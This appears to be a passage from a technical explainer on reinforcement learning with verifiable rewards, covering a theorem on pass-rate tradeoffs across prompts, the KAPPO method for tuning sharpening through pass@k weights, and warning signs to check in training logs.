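*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) proves a theorem about this kind of interference. It assumes a fixed list of strategies, where strategy j solves prompt x with a fixed probability. The policy uses strategy j for a share wⱼ of its responses, the same share on every prompt, and training can change only these shares. A prompt's pass rate is the average of the strategies' success rates on it, weighted by the shares.

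The main assumption, exclusive specialisation, is that each strategy solves some prompts that no other strategy can. The strategies' shares add up to 1, so raising one strategy's share lowers another's, and performance must drop on the prompts that only the other strategy can solve. Any gain in the mean therefore comes with a loss on at least one prompt.

Suppose strategy 1 solves prompt A 80 per cent of the time, strategy 2 solves prompt B 40 per cent of the time, and neither ever solves the other prompt. The model starts by using each strategy half the time. The developer then requires every prompt to keep at least a set fraction of its starting pass rate, called the floor, and maximises the mean pass rate within that limit.

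| Floor | Share of strategy 1 | Prompt A | Prompt B | Mean | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −2.53 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −2.81 |
| None | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | −∞ |

The rows show the paper's "price frontier". With a full floor, the mean can't rise. With a floor of 50 per cent, it rises by 0.05, but the starting model scores higher than the trained one from pass@3 onwards. The sum of logarithms is highest at the starting split, so a developer who wants to maximise it would refuse every trade on this frontier.

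The theorem holds exactly when each prompt can be given a positive weight such that every strategy has the same weighted total. Here, weights of 1 for A and 2 for B work, since 1 × 0.8 equals 2 × 0.4. If no such weights exist, the model can do better on at least one prompt without doing worse on any other.

The theorem holds only if specialisation is strong. In one of the paper's examples, each of three strategies is the best on one of three prompts. The first strategy has success rates of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 on the three prompts, the second has 0.9, 1 and 0.5, and the third has 0.96, 0.96 and 1. A model that uses the first strategy 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent has pass rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5. Switching entirely to the third strategy raises the pass rates on the second and third prompts to 0.96 and 1 and leaves the first unchanged.

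The theorem doesn't settle whether real models face this tradeoff. A language model reads the prompt before it answers, so it can use different strategies on different prompts. If the model in the table learned to do that perfectly, it would reach pass rates of 0.8 and 0.4 at once, a higher mean (0.6) than any point on the frontier. The paper also proves that no prompt's pass rate falls when each prompt has its own independent policy and the updates are exact. Real models fall between fully shared and fully independent policies. Training can also make a strategy work better, which the theoretical model rules out.

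The paper's only evidence about language models is one set of curves published by Zhou. In these, GRPO beat the starting model by 14.9 points at pass@1 but trailed it by 0.8 points at pass@256, as the theory predicts. However, Zhou's method beat the starting model at every k measured. According to the paper, the loss must appear at some larger k, which those data can't confirm or refute. I would treat the theorem as a reason to look for losses and to set floors for important groups, not as proof that gains must cause losses.

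### Using k to control sharpening

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) presents KAPPO, a method that lets the developer adjust sharpening with one number. KAPPO trains for pass@k but doesn't need k new responses to each prompt.

1. Draw 30 responses to each prompt from the starting model and estimate its pass rate.
2. Calculate p*, the pass rate the prompt would have under the best possible policy for pass@k, given a penalty β for moving away from the starting model.
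3. During ordinary training, multiply the reward for a right answer by k(1 − p*)^(k − 1), which is the slope of pass@k at p*.

With k = 1 every multiplier is 1, and a larger k shifts effort towards hard prompts. GRPO's standardisation would cancel a multiplier applied to right-or-wrong rewards, so the multiplier has to be applied to the advantages after standardisation.

Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on MATH and tested them on AIME 2026. Training with k above 1 usually scored lower than ordinary training on pass@1 but higher at larger numbers of attempts. They saw the same pattern on hard programming problems, where responses earned partial credit. The ordinary runs used the same algorithm with k = 1, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But AIME is a small test, so minor differences in the results mean little.

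The weights can change far more abruptly than the formula suggests. With k = 2 and β = 0.0005, the middle of the values tested for one algorithm, a right answer earns 2 on a prompt with no right response among the 30, about 0.005 on a prompt with one, and about 0.002 on a prompt with 29. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.05 has a 21 per cent chance of getting no right response. The multiplier is also fixed before training, so a prompt keeps it even after the model has learned to solve it. A developer who uses these settings should first audit the prompts that had no right response.

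### Warning signs in training logs

Suqin Yuan and colleagues documented a training run that went on too long, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 passes through the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed near 72 per cent. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on prompts the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points after the fifth pass, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

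A drop in the variety of answers is another sign. In Yang's controlled experiment, the starting model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem over 256 attempts. It gave about four after GRPO and about nine after supervised fine-tuning.

| Sign in the log | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Training pass rate rises, held-out pass rate is flat | The model is becoming more reliable on prompts it already solves | Compare with an earlier checkpoint |
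| Pass@1 is steady or rising, pass@256 falls | Sharpening | List the prompts lost and remeasure them |
| Fewer different answers, no gain on hard prompts | The model is settling on a common wrong answer | Count the most frequent answer to each hard prompt |
| Reward jumps on hard prompts, audited accuracy doesn't | The checker accepts wrong answers | Read the rewarded responses |
| A few prompts keep most of the weight and never improve | Those prompts are faulty or too hard | Audit them, then cap the weights |
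| Easy prompts get worse as hard ones improve | The weights are too steep, or the prompts conflict | Reduce ε and compare the losses |
| More responses reach the length limit | Responses are getting longer, which can lower scores by itself | Score again with a higher limit |

Most of these signs can also appear under an average objective. If the comparison run shows the same sign at the same stage, the priority weights are probably not the cause.
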